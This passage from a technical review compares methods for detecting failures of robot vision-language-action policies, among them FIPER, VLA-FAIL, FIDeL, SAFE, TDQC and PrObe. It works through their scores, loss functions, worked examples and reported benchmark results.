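Activations can also differ in ways that don't affect behaviour. The last layer of a VLA turns a long vector into a much shorter one that describes the action, so many changes to the long vector don't change the action. *VLA-FAIL* uses this to explain why different positions in the action chunk need separate statistics. For the same reason, a new tablecloth can increase the Mahalanobis distance without changing the robot's movement.

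### Adding a second signal

FIPER raises an alarm only if the policy's image embeddings are unusual and its actions are uncertain. It uses random network distillation (RND) to detect unusual embeddings. To measure uncertainty, it samples many action chunks for the same observation and computes how widely the planned positions of the robot's hand are scattered. If the samples fall into two tight groups, for example one on each side of a pot, the uncertainty is still low. FIPER sums each score over recent steps, because policies often recover from a single odd observation.

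Römer and colleagues tested the two signals separately and together. The table gives balanced accuracy.

| Task | Unusual embeddings | Uncertain actions | Both (FIPER) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks (simulated) | 59% | 65% | 66% |
| Stacking blocks (simulated) | 70% | 73% | 73% |
| Pushing a T-shaped object (simulated) | 55% | 71% | 71% |
| Folding a rope (real) | 72% | 82% | 85% |
| Pushing a chair (real) | 80% | 80% | 96% |
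| Average | 67% | 74% | 78% |

Uncertain actions were at least as good a signal as unusual embeddings on every task. Adding the embeddings helped a lot with the chair, but only a little with the rope and hardly at all in simulation.

Requiring both signals reduced false alarms. FIPER caught 92% of failures with a false-positive rate of 35%. With the same type of threshold, raising an alarm on either signal caught every failure but interrupted 95% of successful rollouts. A more cautious threshold lowered FIPER's false-positive rate to 16%, but it then caught only 72% of failures. Römer and colleagues chose the window length and threshold type that worked best across the same tasks, so results on a new task would probably be somewhat worse.

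*VLA-FAIL* uses the opposite rule and raises an alarm if either the Mahalanobis distance or the disagreement between successive action chunks (action consistency) is high. The reasoning is that some failures show up in only one of these signals. The distance tended to work better when the policy endlessly repeated a failed attempt or fell back on a default movement, and action consistency worked better when the robot moved in jerks. The next table gives the AUPRC for π0.5 on the real tasks, with about 80 rollouts each.

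| Task | Mahalanobis distance | Action consistency | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Drawer | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Cups | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Kitchen | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Stack T | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Mixer | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

These numbers give limited support to *VLA-FAIL*'s claim that only the combination is reliable across tasks. Action consistency alone averages 0.83, the combination 0.77 and the distance 0.72. In the kitchen and blocks tasks, adding the distance made a nearly perfect detector much worse. With X-VLA, action consistency and the combination both average about 0.94, and the distance 0.91.

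The evidence for the distance is stronger when it is used as an early warning. *VLA-FAIL* also reports a measure that accounts for both precision and the time until the alarm, where lower is better. On LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with added disturbances, X-VLA's average was 0.27 for action consistency and 0.18 for the combination. For π0.5, the two averages were almost equal, at 0.46 and 0.47.

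The either-or rule also catches more failures once the thresholds are fixed. In the four LIBERO-Plus suites, the distance caught between 20% and 44% of π0.5's failures, action consistency between 58% and 93%, and the combination between 78% and 94%. But the combination had lower precision than action consistency in every suite, and in one it fell from 0.68 to 0.48. The extra false alarms may be acceptable if a missed failure could hurt someone. FIPER's rule is more suitable for a robot that often works in unfamiliar places.

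### Filtering out harmless changes

Another way to handle benign novelty is to detect anything unusual first and then filter out what doesn't matter. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) describes FIDeL, a system that works this way. FIDeL uses a separate image encoder instead of the policy's activations, but one could add the same kind of filter to an activation-based detector.

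FIDeL divides each camera image into patches and stores the mean and standard deviation of every patch feature at each time step of the demonstrations. For every stored time step, it matches the patches of a new image to the stored ones to minimize the total mismatch. It measures the mismatch between patches with a Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations. The anomaly score is the total mismatch at the best-fitting time step, so a robot that works more slowly than the demonstrator doesn't automatically look abnormal.

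If enough patches exceed their thresholds, FIDeL passes the case to a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. The model receives a description of the task, the current image, the matching image from a demonstration and a heatmap of the suspicious regions. It then classifies the change as harmless or as a failure.

Rolland and colleagues tested FIDeL both on BotFails, a dataset they recorded with a remote-controlled arm on ten household and industrial tasks, and on a soldering task performed by a learned policy. The recordings contain harmless anomalies, such as someone walking past in the background while the robot pours coffee, as well as failures, such as a spilled cup. Without the filter, FIDeL detected anomalies of either kind in single images with an AUROC of 0.71 on BotFails and 0.87 on soldering, compared with 0.65 and 0.83 for LogpZO.

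They then counted harmless anomalies as normal, which made the same detector look much worse. On the soldering task, the share of normal images without a false alarm dropped by 23%. Adding the filter recovered part of this loss. The complete system caught 85.8% of the images that showed a failure, but it also raised a false alarm on 25.2% of the others, which is still far too many for a robot that stops at each alarm.

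The filter also rejected a few correct alarms in the soldering task. Each call to the vision-language model takes computing time, so a first stage that flags everything would slow the monitor down. The filter cannot catch failures that the first stage misses. According to *VLA-FAIL*, a failure can look normal in both activations and actions, for example when a policy confidently stops before the task is done or ignores its instruction.

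## Training a classifier on successful and failed rollouts

A detector trained only on successful rollouts scores a harmless change, such as a new tablecloth, and a failure, such as a dropped pot, only by how unusual each is. A classifier that is also trained on labelled failures can learn which changes in the activations accompany failure and which are harmless. *SAFE*, from June 2025, trains a single classifier on rollouts from several tasks and tests it on tasks left out of the training data. Several later studies build on its design or use it as a baseline.

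### From the last layer to one vector

The method records the output of the policy's last layer at every control step. This usually requires a hook, a function that copies a layer's output each time the network runs. Each step yields one vector for each action token in OpenVLA and π0-FAST, and one for each future action in each round of correction in π0.

*SAFE* pools these vectors by taking the first, the last or the average, or by joining the first and last end to end. For π0, it chooses a method separately for the future actions and for the rounds. Taking the first action and the last round, for example, gives the vector for the robot's next movement when the action expert has nearly finished computing it. In the first round, the action expert still works from random numbers, so its vectors mostly reflect the observation.

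Each rollout consists of a sequence of vectors e₁, e₂, …, one per step, and a label y, which is 1 if the rollout failed and 0 if it succeeded.

### Two scores and their losses

*SAFE* describes two versions of the classifier. SAFE-MLP uses a feed-forward network with two layers and 256 hidden units, which processes each step separately. A sigmoid squeezes the network's output into a number p between 0 and 1, and the failure score is the running total of these numbers:

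s_t = p₁ + p₂ + … + p_t

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output p | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Score s | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.9 |

One odd step adds at most 1 to the score, while a lasting problem raises it quickly. Because the score never falls, it can't show that the robot has recovered. It also tends to be higher in longer rollouts, so the alarm threshold has to change over time.

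Training pushes the scores of failed rollouts up towards their maximum, which is t at step t, and those of successful rollouts down towards 0:

loss = Σ (t − s_t) for a failed rollout, and Σ s_t for a successful one

The rollout in the table has a loss of 0.9 + 1.8 + 2.6 + 2.9 + 3.1 = 11.3 if it failed and 3.7 if it succeeded.

This loss has two side effects. The first output, p₁, is part of all five running totals and p₅ is part of only one, so the first step of this rollout gets five times the weight of the last, although the mistake in a failed rollout usually comes later. (*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* describes the weight as increasing over time, which doesn't match the printed formula.) The loss also pushes each output towards 0 or 1 instead of towards a probability. If four of ten rollouts fail after passing through indistinguishable states, the average loss at that step is proportional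 to 0.4(1 − p) + 0.6p = 0.4 + 0.2p, which is lowest at p = 0. *SAFE* weights the two classes by their inverse frequency, so the best output switches from 0 to 1 when the share of failures among such rollouts passes the overall failure rate instead of one half, but it is still 0 or 1.

SAFE-LSTM uses a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries a memory of earlier steps forward and updates it with each new vector. It has one layer with 256 hidden units, followed by a linear layer and a sigmoid, so its score stays between 0 and 1 and can fall again. Its loss is binary cross-entropy:

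loss = −Σ [y log s_t + (1 − y) log(1 − s_t)]

A score of 0.8 adds 0.22 to the loss if the rollout failed and 1.61 if it succeeded. *SAFE* prints this formula without the minus sign. Minimising the printed version would reward wrong scores, so the omission is almost certainly a typo.

### Choosing the layer, the pooling and the size of the probe

*SAFE* chose the pooling method separately for each policy and detector, using the AUROC on held-out rollouts from the seen tasks. Its appendix lists the options and which ones were chosen, but not how well the others did, so it is unclear how much the choice matters. For the real robot, *SAFE* averaged the vectors over the tokens without searching over the options. All its experiments use the last layer, and it leaves combining several layers to future work.

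Later studies chose different layers. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* averages OpenVLA's activations across layers but takes π0's from the end of the action expert in the last round. Podolinsky and colleagues use the 18th layer of π0.5's backbone and the 16th of GR00T's, but acknowledge that they did not analyse this choice systematically. The last layer comes just before the action, so it may have lost information about the scene that doesn't affect the next movement. A backbone layer probably keeps more of that information but contains less about the movement itself.

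The earlier tests of novelty scores on π0.5 suggest that the choice of activations matters. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* also averages activations over time, in windows of several steps. Windows of moderate length worked better than short ones. The best window for π0 was eight steps, which was also how often the policy computed a new action chunk.

The length of the pooled vector largely determines the size of the probe. Podolinsky and colleagues use a vector of 6,144 numbers, which gives the first layer of SAFE-MLP about 1.6 million weights and SAFE-LSTM about 6.6 million. But the training set in the LIBERO experiments contains only 210 rollouts (60% of the 50 rollouts from each of seven tasks), and so only 210 independent labels. The many steps in each rollout share one label and are often nearly identical.

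A large probe can fit so few labels by memorising the training tasks. Suppose the policy fails at the pot task in eight of ten attempts and at the mug task in one of ten. A probe that recognises the pot can do well on both tasks without detecting any mistake, but this won't help when the robot has to open a drawer. *SAFE* uses small networks and a penalty on the squared weights to try to prevent this overfitting. But it sets the strength of the penalty using new rollouts of the training tasks, and a probe that has memorised which tasks are hard will do well on those too.

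A memory of earlier steps does not always improve the detector. When *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* retested both versions on unseen LIBERO tasks, SAFE-MLP had the higher balanced accuracy, with 0.78 against 0.69 on OpenVLA and 0.80 against 0.61 on π0. With the paper's own training objective, an LSTM did better than a feed-forward network, averaging 0.84 against 0.77 on OpenVLA and 0.89 against 0.74 on π0 over seen and unseen tasks. The best architecture thus depends on the loss, and SAFE-MLP's running total already acts as a simple memory.

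### Results on seen and unseen tasks

*SAFE* tested its detectors on OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST with the ten LIBERO-10 tasks, three of which supplied no training data. It also tested them on a reproduction of π0 in SimplerEnv, a simulator that imitates real robot scenes. This test used two types of robot with four tasks each, and one task per robot also supplied no training data. The simulation results are averaged over three random splits of the tasks. Failed rollouts last longer than successful ones in LIBERO, so *SAFE* cut all rollouts of a LIBERO task to the same length before computing the AUROC.

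The real-world test used π0-FAST on a Franka arm with 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer, pressing a button and unfolding a cloth. Each task had 30 successful and 30 failed rollouts. Each of the five splits held out three tasks.

The most informative baselines are distance scores, because they use the same activations and the same labels:

score = distance to stored successes − distance to stored failures

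These methods also learn from failures, unlike the novelty scores discussed earlier. Comparing them shows what training a network adds over storing the labelled examples. The table gives AUROC. Cosine nearest neighbours compares the directions of two activations and ignores their lengths.

| | SAFE-MLP | SAFE-LSTM | Cosine nearest neighbours | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO, unseen | 0.735 | 0.725 | 0.695 | 0.589 |
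| π0-FAST, LIBERO, unseen | 0.804 | 0.845 | 0.846 | 0.838 |
| π0, LIBERO, unseen | 0.733 | 0.711 | 0.703 | 0.743 |
| π0 reproduction, SimplerEnv, unseen | 0.848 | 0.801 | 0.713 | 0.528 |
| Simulation average, unseen | 0.780 | 0.770 | 0.739 | 0.675 |
| Simulation average, seen | 0.814 | 0.823 | 0.813 | 0.803 |
| Real arm, unseen | 0.642 | 0.587 | 0.595 | 0.539 |
| Real arm, seen | 0.868 | 0.773 | 0.802 | 0.755 |

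In simulation, SAFE-MLP and cosine nearest neighbours perform almost equally on seen tasks, but SAFE-MLP leads by 0.041 on unseen ones. This may be because the stored examples for a seen task include other attempts at the same task, so objects and background hardly affect the comparison. For an unseen task, all stored examples come from other scenes, and differences between scenes can outweigh the signs of a mistake.

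Suppose an activation has only two numbers. The first depends on the scene, and the second is 0 in normal behaviour and 1 after a mistake. The nearest stored success is (0, 0) and the nearest stored failure is (2, 1). In a new scene, normal behaviour gives the activation (6, 0), which is 6 from the success and 4.12 from the failure. Its score is the first distance minus the second, or 1.88. In another scene, a mistake gives (−4, 1), which has a score of 4.12 − 6 = −1.88. The distance score therefore ranks the normal behaviour as the more likely failure. A classifier trained on several tasks can give the first number little weight, because it doesn't predict failure consistently across them.

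Most of SAFE-MLP's advantage in the simulation average comes from SimplerEnv, where it leads by 0.135 on a single unseen task per robot. Across the three LIBERO settings, it leads by only 0.009 on average, and it is behind with π0-FAST.

The retest by Podolinsky and colleagues is stronger evidence because it covered more tasks, although it used activations from the backbone instead of the last layer. The next table gives results on LIBERO-X, using the same early-detection measure as their comparison of labelling strategies. Random alarms would score about 20.

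| What the unseen tasks contain | Evaluated on | SAFE-MLP | SAFE-LSTM | Mahalanobis distance | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks | seen | 59.3 | 64.6 | 69.6 | 70.5 |
| New tasks | unseen | 42.3 | 40.4 | 30.6 | 28.5 |
| New combinations | seen | 53.7 | 64.7 | 64.4 | 65.4 |
| New combinations | unseen | 46.2 | 41.2 | 22.3 | 19.7 |
| New skills | seen | 56.8 | 62.5 | 71.2 | 68.5 |
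| New skills | unseen | 23.5 | 30.1 | 15.9 | 19.0 |

The distance scores match or beat both classifiers on seen tasks but fall to about chance on new combinations and skills. Training a classifier reduces this drop, but both classifiers still get much worse. Distances are a reasonable choice for a robot that always repeats the same few tasks, if it has enough memory. In this test, the Euclidean score had to store about 3 gigabytes of activations, compared with 6 megabytes for SAFE-MLP.

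Other repetitions show how uncertain the individual results are. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) averaged over 21 splits instead of three. On unseen LIBERO tasks, SAFE-MLP had an AUROC of 0.70 with OpenVLA, 0.68 with π0-FAST and 0.80 with π0. The π0-FAST result is 0.12 lower than in *SAFE*, and the π0 one is 0.06 higher.

On the real arm, the hardest test, SAFE-MLP beat every baseline, but its AUROC of 0.64 on unseen tasks is not far above chance. This result required collecting 390 failed rollouts on the physical robot.

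### Is there a shared "failure zone"?

*SAFE* explains the transfer to unseen tasks with a "failure zone", a region of activation space that the policy enters when it fails, whatever the task. The claim began with the two-dimensional plot mentioned earlier, a t-SNE plot of π0-FAST's activations on LIBERO-10. The t-SNE method arranges long vectors on a plane so that close neighbours stay close.

A t-SNE plot is weak evidence for a cluster. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) gives an example in which the original points are all nearly the same distance apart, yet the plot shows two clear groups. In another example, the data divide easily into two groups apart from one badly placed point, but the plot shows a shapeless cloud. So a t-SNE plot can't establish that a failure zone exists, and the lack of visible separation on the real arm doesn't rule one out.

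The distance scores are a better test because they use the full activations. With π0-FAST, the Mahalanobis, Euclidean and cosine distances all reached an AUROC of about 0.84 on unseen LIBERO tasks. Failures in a new task must therefore have been closer to earlier failures than successes were, which is consistent with the claim. With OpenVLA, the Mahalanobis and Euclidean distances reached only 0.59 and 0.55, and the plot shows many small groups instead of one zone. *SAFE* attributes these groups to the policy's tendency to freeze or shake in one position, which produces nearly identical activations for many steps.

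SAFE-MLP still reached 0.735 on unseen tasks with OpenVLA, so a classifier can find a signal that different tasks share even when their failures do not form a single cluster. This transfer matters more for detecting failures than whether they cluster.

Neither result shows that the policy has the abstract knowledge of failure that *SAFE* suggests it has. When π0-FAST fails on LIBERO, its movements typically become unstable and the arm ends up in a strange position outside the camera's view. Images without an arm look alike in every task, so they could produce a failure zone by themselves. Failed rollouts also run longer than successful ones, so some of the late steps in the plot have no successful counterpart. On this policy, SAFE-MLP flagged 40% of the failures after the first step, when the only information available was the starting scene, the instruction and the policy's first plan.

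Transfer also seems to depend on how similar the tasks are. *SAFE* suggests that failures on the Franka arm have no common meaning because its 13 tasks are so diverse. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues' results on another real robot, a WidowX arm, fit this explanation. Its eight tasks were all pick-and-place, and SAFE-MLP reached an AUROC of 0.83 on the unseen ones. However, the WidowX arm ran OpenVLA and the Franka arm ran π0-FAST, so the policy could also explain the difference.

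### Training each step on the next prediction

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues wanted a score that can be read as a probability of success. SAFE-MLP's score can't be read this way because it is a running total whose maximum possible value rises with every step, and they argue that rescaling it afterwards would be arbitrary. SAFE-LSTM's score stays between 0 and 1, but its training uses the final outcome directly as the label for every step.

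Their method, TDQC, borrows temporal-difference learning from reinforcement learning. The classifier predicts the probability of success f_t, and the loss compares each prediction with the next one. Only the last prediction is compared with the outcome, which here is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

loss = Σ (f_t − f_{t+1})² + (f_T − outcome)²

Suppose a robot carries a pot correctly for three steps and drops it at the fourth, and the predictions of success are 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1. The loss compares each prediction with the next one, and the last with the outcome, so its terms are 0, 0.01, 0.36 and 0.01. The largest correction therefore applies to the prediction just before the drop. Comparing every prediction with the outcome would give 0.64, 0.64, 0.49 and 0.01, and would most heavily penalise the predictions made while the robot was carrying the pot correctly. During training, a slowly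 updated copy of the network supplies the next prediction, which keeps the targets stable.

With unlimited data, both approaches would predict the same probability of success given everything that has happened so far. With few rollouts, the temporal-difference version is less affected by chance in individual rollouts. *ActProbe* (2026) describes TDQC as keeping the original detectors' inputs and network and replacing only the training targets.

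The table shows how TDQC changed SAFE-LSTM on unseen tasks. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. UniVLA is another VLA that outputs actions as tokens.

| | Brier score, original | Brier score, TDQC | AUROC, original | AUROC, TDQC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.255 | 0.218 | 0.690 | 0.651 |
| OpenVLA, WidowX arm | 0.213 | 0.153 | 0.700 | 0.708 |
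| UniVLA, LIBERO | 0.162 | 0.100 | 0.681 | 0.643 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 0.148 | 0.163 | 0.859 | 0.855 |
| π0-FAST, Franka arm | 0.288 | 0.215 | 0.567 | 0.684 |
| π0, LIBERO | 0.172 | 0.097 | 0.650 | 0.829 |

The Brier score improved in five of the six settings. On the Franka arm, where half the rollouts failed, always predicting a 50% chance of failure would give a score of 0.25. The original SAFE-LSTM did worse than this baseline, and TDQC did better.

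TDQC affected AUROC less consistently, raising it a lot on the Franka arm and with π0 but lowering it in three other settings. For the feed-forward network, TDQC gave a lower AUROC on unseen tasks than per-step cross-entropy in all six settings, although it improved the Brier score in five. TDQC is therefore most useful when an operator needs a realistic estimate of the chance of success. If the monitor only has to rank rollouts by risk, the original losses are often as good or better.

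## Training objectives that separate normal from error states

The losses discussed so far compare a detector's score with the outcome of the rollout or with the detector's own next score. Some methods add a contrastive loss, which compares examples with each other. It pulls the detector's vectors or scores for similar states together and pushes those for normal and error states apart. This is meant to make errors easier to detect.

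### Shaping the detector or shaping the policy

Nearly all of these methods freeze the policy, so the loss can only change the detector. If θ stands for the policy's weights and φ for the detector's, training solves

minimise over φ: L_error(g_φ(h_θ(x)), y)

where h_θ(x) is the activation for observation x, g_φ is the detector and y is the label. The activation for a given image stays exactly the same throughout training. If a plot of the trained detector's vectors shows normal and error states in two tidy groups, it shows how the detector has learned to sort the activations, not how the policy arranges them. Nor can any loss add information that the activation lacks.

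Yeh and colleagues train PrObe on the output of the policy's image encoder, which they keep frozen. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) attaches a failure-prediction head to a frozen policy and labels each frame with the outcome of its rollout, as *SAFE* does. *SEES* (2026) adds a head that estimates how far the task has progressed and whether it is finished. It freezes every existing parameter, including those that output actions, so the new head doesn't change how the robot moves unless someone acts on its output.

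Two t-SNE plots in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* show the same OpenVLA activations with different labels. When every step of a failed rollout counts as a failure, failures overlap heavily with successes. When the steps before the failure's onset count as normal, the two classes separate much more clearly. This difference comes only from the labels, but one could easily mistake it for a change in the policy.

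Joint training would instead solve

minimise over θ and φ: L_action(θ) + λ·L_error(θ, φ)

so the error loss would also change the layers that produce the actions. *Contrastive Representation Regularization for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes a method of this form, but it uses the robot's own state instead of error labels. It adds a contrastive loss to the action loss and thereby brings the backbone's representations of two observations closer together when the robot's joints are in similar positions. The same recipe with error labels would shape the policy's own representation of errors.

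Other methods let failure data influence the policy less directly. *Failing Forward* (2026) trains one action generator on successful rollouts and another, in parallel, only on failed ones. *WorldGuide* (2026) uses a contrastive loss to separate successes from failures inside a world model, then uses that model to reward the policy. A linear classifier on the world model's predictions separated impending failures from the late stages of successful rollouts with an AUROC of 0.87. *FIERCE* (2026) turns failure predictions into penalties during policy training. None of these methods adds an error-detection loss to the policy's own layers.

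Joint training could make errors easier to detect, because the policy's layers could learn to separate normal from error states. But the policy might then behave differently and make different mistakes, so a detector trained on its old failures might no longer work. *FIERCE* treats it as an open empirical question whether a failure score stays calibrated after a policy update. A successful probe on a frozen policy also shows that the policy encoded error information as a by-product of learning to act. After joint training, a successful probe would be weaker evidence of this, because the information might be there only as a result of the error loss.

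### How PrObe computes its score

PrObe monitors few-shot imitation policies, in which an image encoder turns each camera frame into a vector of 256 numbers and another part of the policy condenses the demonstrations into a single vector, the task embedding. PrObe takes both vectors as input and outputs the probability of an error at each frame.

The pattern extractor, PrObe's first component, processes each frame's vector separately. The table follows a vector of only three numbers, with made-up gate values.

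| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Policy's vector for the frame | (3, −4, 12) |
| Divide by its length, 13 | (0.23, −0.31, 0.92) |
| Importance of each number, from the gate | (0.9, 0.1, 0.5) |
| Multiply each number's sign by its importance | (0.9, −0.1, 0.5) |

Dividing by the length removes any change that scales all the numbers equally. If a different background doubled the whole vector to (6, −8, 24), the result would be the same. Yeh and colleagues include this step to reduce bias from new scenes. The gate, a linear layer followed by a sigmoid, learns which numbers matter for detecting errors. Because PrObe then keeps only the signs, the original sizes can affect the result only through the gate. In this example, the 12 counts for less than the 3, although it was by far the largest number.

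The last step, instance normalisation, shifts and rescales the numbers of each example separately to a standard mean and spread. Yeh and colleagues call the result a pattern. They considered replacing each vector with a discrete code, but the required code length might have varied from task to task.

An LSTM then processes the patterns frame by frame and outputs the "pattern flow". This flow should develop differently in successful and failed rollouts, even if no single frame looks wrong. Yeh and colleagues preferred an LSTM to a transformer because the frames arrive one at a time and neighbouring frames contain the most important information.

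To compare the rollout with the demonstrations, PrObe passes the task embedding through instance normalisation, a linear layer and a tanh function, which brings it into a similar space to the pattern flow. It then concatenates the two vectors and computes the error score from them. The demonstrations are necessary because some movements are wrong only in context. In one test task, the robot must put a mug into the bowl that the demonstrator used, but the table also holds a second bowl. Without the demonstrations, no detector can recognise that placing the mug neatly in the second bowl is an error.

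### PrObe's three losses

PrObe's training minimises a weighted sum of three losses. One, binary cross-entropy, compares the error score with the correct label at every frame. The labels exist because Yeh and colleagues staged the failures themselves.

The second loss, an L1 loss, is the average absolute value of the numbers in the patterns. It encourages sparse patterns, in which most numbers are near zero, so that a change in the few others is easy to notice. Unless instance normalisation has a trainable scale, it fixes the spread of the numbers, so training cannot lower this loss by shrinking them all. For example, (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1.41, −1.41, 0, 0) have the same mean and spread, but the second, sparser pattern has a lower loss because its absolute values add up to 2.83 rather than 4.

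The third loss is a triplet loss, which works on groups of three frames from failed rollouts. The anchor and the positive frame belong to the same class, for example two error frames, while the negative frame belongs to the other. The loss is

loss = max(‖a − p‖ − ‖a − n‖ + m_t, 0)

where a, p and n are the detector's vectors for the three frames. It is zero once the negative is further from the anchor than the positive is, by at least the margin m_t. Yeh and colleagues list this loss as unsupervised, but choosing the frames requires knowing which of them are errors.

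An ordinary triplet loss uses the same margin m for every triplet. PrObe's margin also depends on time:

m_t = m(1 − α(d_ap − d_an))

Here d_ap is the time between the anchor and the positive, d_an is the time between the anchor and the negative, and both are capped at a maximum. Suppose a gripper misses a mug and the error begins at frame 21. Let m = 1, α = 0.1, ‖a − p‖ = 0.5 and ‖a − n‖ = 1.4.

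| Anchor | Positive | Negative | Time gaps (d_ap, d_an) | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| frame 21 | frame 25 | frame 20 | 4, 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| frame 24 | frame 25 | frame 20 | 1, 4 | 1.3 | 0.4 |

With a fixed margin of 1, the loss would be 0.1 in both cases. With the time-dependent margin, this separation is enough when the normal frame comes just before the error frame, but a larger separation is required when the frames are further apart.

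Frames 20 and 21 look almost identical, and the LSTM has had only one frame to update its memory, so their vectors should be similar even though their labels differ. Requiring a large gap between them would force the detector to exaggerate tiny differences that may have nothing to do with the missed grasp, and Yeh and colleagues warn that this could mislead it. By frame 24, the empty gripper has begun to rise, so the two states are easier to tell apart.

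PrObe detects errors with a delay, which Yeh and colleagues attribute to waiting for the pattern flow to change. In a set of annotated rollouts, its score typically rose within five frames of the error. In one failure, the mug fell off the table and the simulation stopped immediately, leaving only six frames to detect the error. PrObe's score had just begun to rise when the rollout ended. The smaller margin around the onset may add to the delay, but Yeh and colleagues did not test this.

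### Results on seven tasks

Yeh and colleagues tested PrObe on seven simulated tasks, ranging from closing a drawer to packing boxes in a factory. The tests used 153 environments that were new to both the policy and the detector. The three policies, NaiveDC, DCT and SCAN, differ in how they condense the demonstrations. Each policy made 20 attempts per environment, and success rates ranged from 9% to 91%, depending on the policy and task.

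Four detectors that learn their own image encoders serve as baselines for PrObe. SVDDED measures how far the current frame is from the average demonstration frame and is trained only on successes. TaskEmbED compares single frames with the demonstrations. LSTMED uses the rollout history but no demonstrations, and DCTED uses a transformer to compare the rollout history with the demonstrations. The table gives the average over all 21 combinations of task and policy.

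| Detector | Parameters | Average AUROC | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVDDED | 11.3 million | 0.52 | 1 of 21 |
| TaskEmbED | 11.5 million | 0.66 | 1 of 21 |
| LSTMED | 11.9 million | 0.67 | 4 of 21 |
| DCTED | 14.5 million | 0.67 | 0 of 21 |
| PrObe | 0.65 million | 0.78 | 15 of 21 |

PrObe also had the highest AUPRC in 17 of the 21 cases. Its lead is large on average, but some wins are tiny. For example, when SCAN pushed an object under a shelf, PrObe reached an AUROC of 0.676 and LSTMED reached 0.673.

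Four of PrObe's six losses on AUROC came with the DCT policy, three of them to LSTMED. Yeh and colleagues attribute some of these losses to errors that always occur at a particular time, such as the end of the rollout, and can be recognised without the demonstrations. An LSTM that has learned when errors usually happen has an advantage in detecting them. PrObe also did badly when the error was slight. When the robot left the drawer open by a small gap, for example, the pattern flow hardly changed. On this task with DCT, even SVDDED, by far the weakest detector on average, beat PrObe by 0.84 to 0.77.

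These scores count alarms over whole rollouts because the new environments had no labels for single frames, so they do not measure whether an alarm came at the right moment. The evidence on timing comes from one policy on one task, and Yeh and colleagues present it as plots of selected rollouts rather than as an average delay.

In a smaller test, DCT pressed a button with the camera moved slightly away from the table. PrObe's AUROC fell by 3.6%, less than that of any other detector. DCTED's fell by 5.9% and SVDDED's by 15.3%. The smaller drop is consistent with PrObe's design for new scenes, but the test does not show which part of that design was responsible.

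### Do the policy's features deserve the credit?

The experiment was meant to test whether the policy's features are better for detecting errors than those of a separate image encoder. But PrObe differs from the other detectors in its features, architecture and losses, so its lead could be due to any or all of them.

The difference in size is also inconclusive. Yeh and colleagues stress that PrObe outperforms the other detectors with less than a tenth of the parameters, but this count leaves out the policy's encoder, on which PrObe depends. The other detectors have to train their own encoders, which may overfit to the training rooms.

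An ablation on SCAN's attempts to place a mug in a bowl allows a rough separation. It tests a simplified PrObe that still uses the policy's features but replaces the pattern extractor with a linear layer and instance normalisation. The table compares this version with the two strongest competitors on the same task and policy.

| Detector | Source of features | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTMED | own encoder | 0.705 | 0.710 |
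| DCTED | own encoder | 0.748 | 0.706 |
| Simplified PrObe | policy | 0.766 | 0.722 |
| Full PrObe | policy | 0.801 | 0.807 |

The simplified version of PrObe beats the competitors by only 0.018 in AUROC and 0.012 in AUPRC. The full version adds another 0.035 and 0.085, so most of PrObe's lead in this case came from its architecture and losses rather than the policy's features. The simplified version's small lead is also uncertain, because DCTED's results had standard deviations of 0.04 to 0.08 when Yeh and colleagues repeated the task with five random seeds.

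The ablation also gives little evidence about what each loss contributes. Three intermediate versions, each missing some of the components, reached AUROCs between 0.783 and 0.790. The full detector's lead over them is about as large as PrObe's variation between seeds, which was 0.006 to 0.017. The gains in AUPRC were somewhat larger, at 0.02 to 0.04.

PrObe's average AUROC was higher with NaiveDC (0.79), which succeeded in only 44% of attempts on average, than with DCT (0.76), which succeeded in 73%. This is the opposite of what one might expect if the policy's features help because they contain knowledge of the task, since a better policy should then supply better features. But a weak policy may also make more obvious mistakes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the quality of the features.

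The results support PrObe as a complete system, but not the claim that policy features are better than separately learned ones. Two more runs would test that claim, one using PrObe's architecture with its own image encoder and the other using LSTMED or DCTED with the policy's features.

### Finding the failing steps from rollout labels

PrObe's triplet loss requires labels showing which frames are errors, but most VLA recordings are labeled only with the outcome. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, from May 2026, tries to get a similar separation from outcomes alone. It uses multiple-instance learning, which here assumes that at least one step in a failed rollout should look like a failure and that no step in a successful rollout should.

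The detector is an LSTM that gives each step a score between 0 and 1. The inter-trajectory loss compares the highest score in a failed rollout with the highest score in a successful one:

L_inter = max(0, m_r − highest failed score + highest successful score)

Suppose the scores are as follows.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed rollout | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
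| Successful rollout | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With m_r = 1, the loss is 1 − 0.8 + 0.4 = 0.6. Training can reduce it by raising the failed rollout's score at step 5 or lowering the successful rollout's score at step 3, where the robot may have hesitated briefly and then recovered. The loss does not require high scores for the early steps of the failed rollout, which may have been normal, but *SAFE* trains the detector to give all of those steps a high score.

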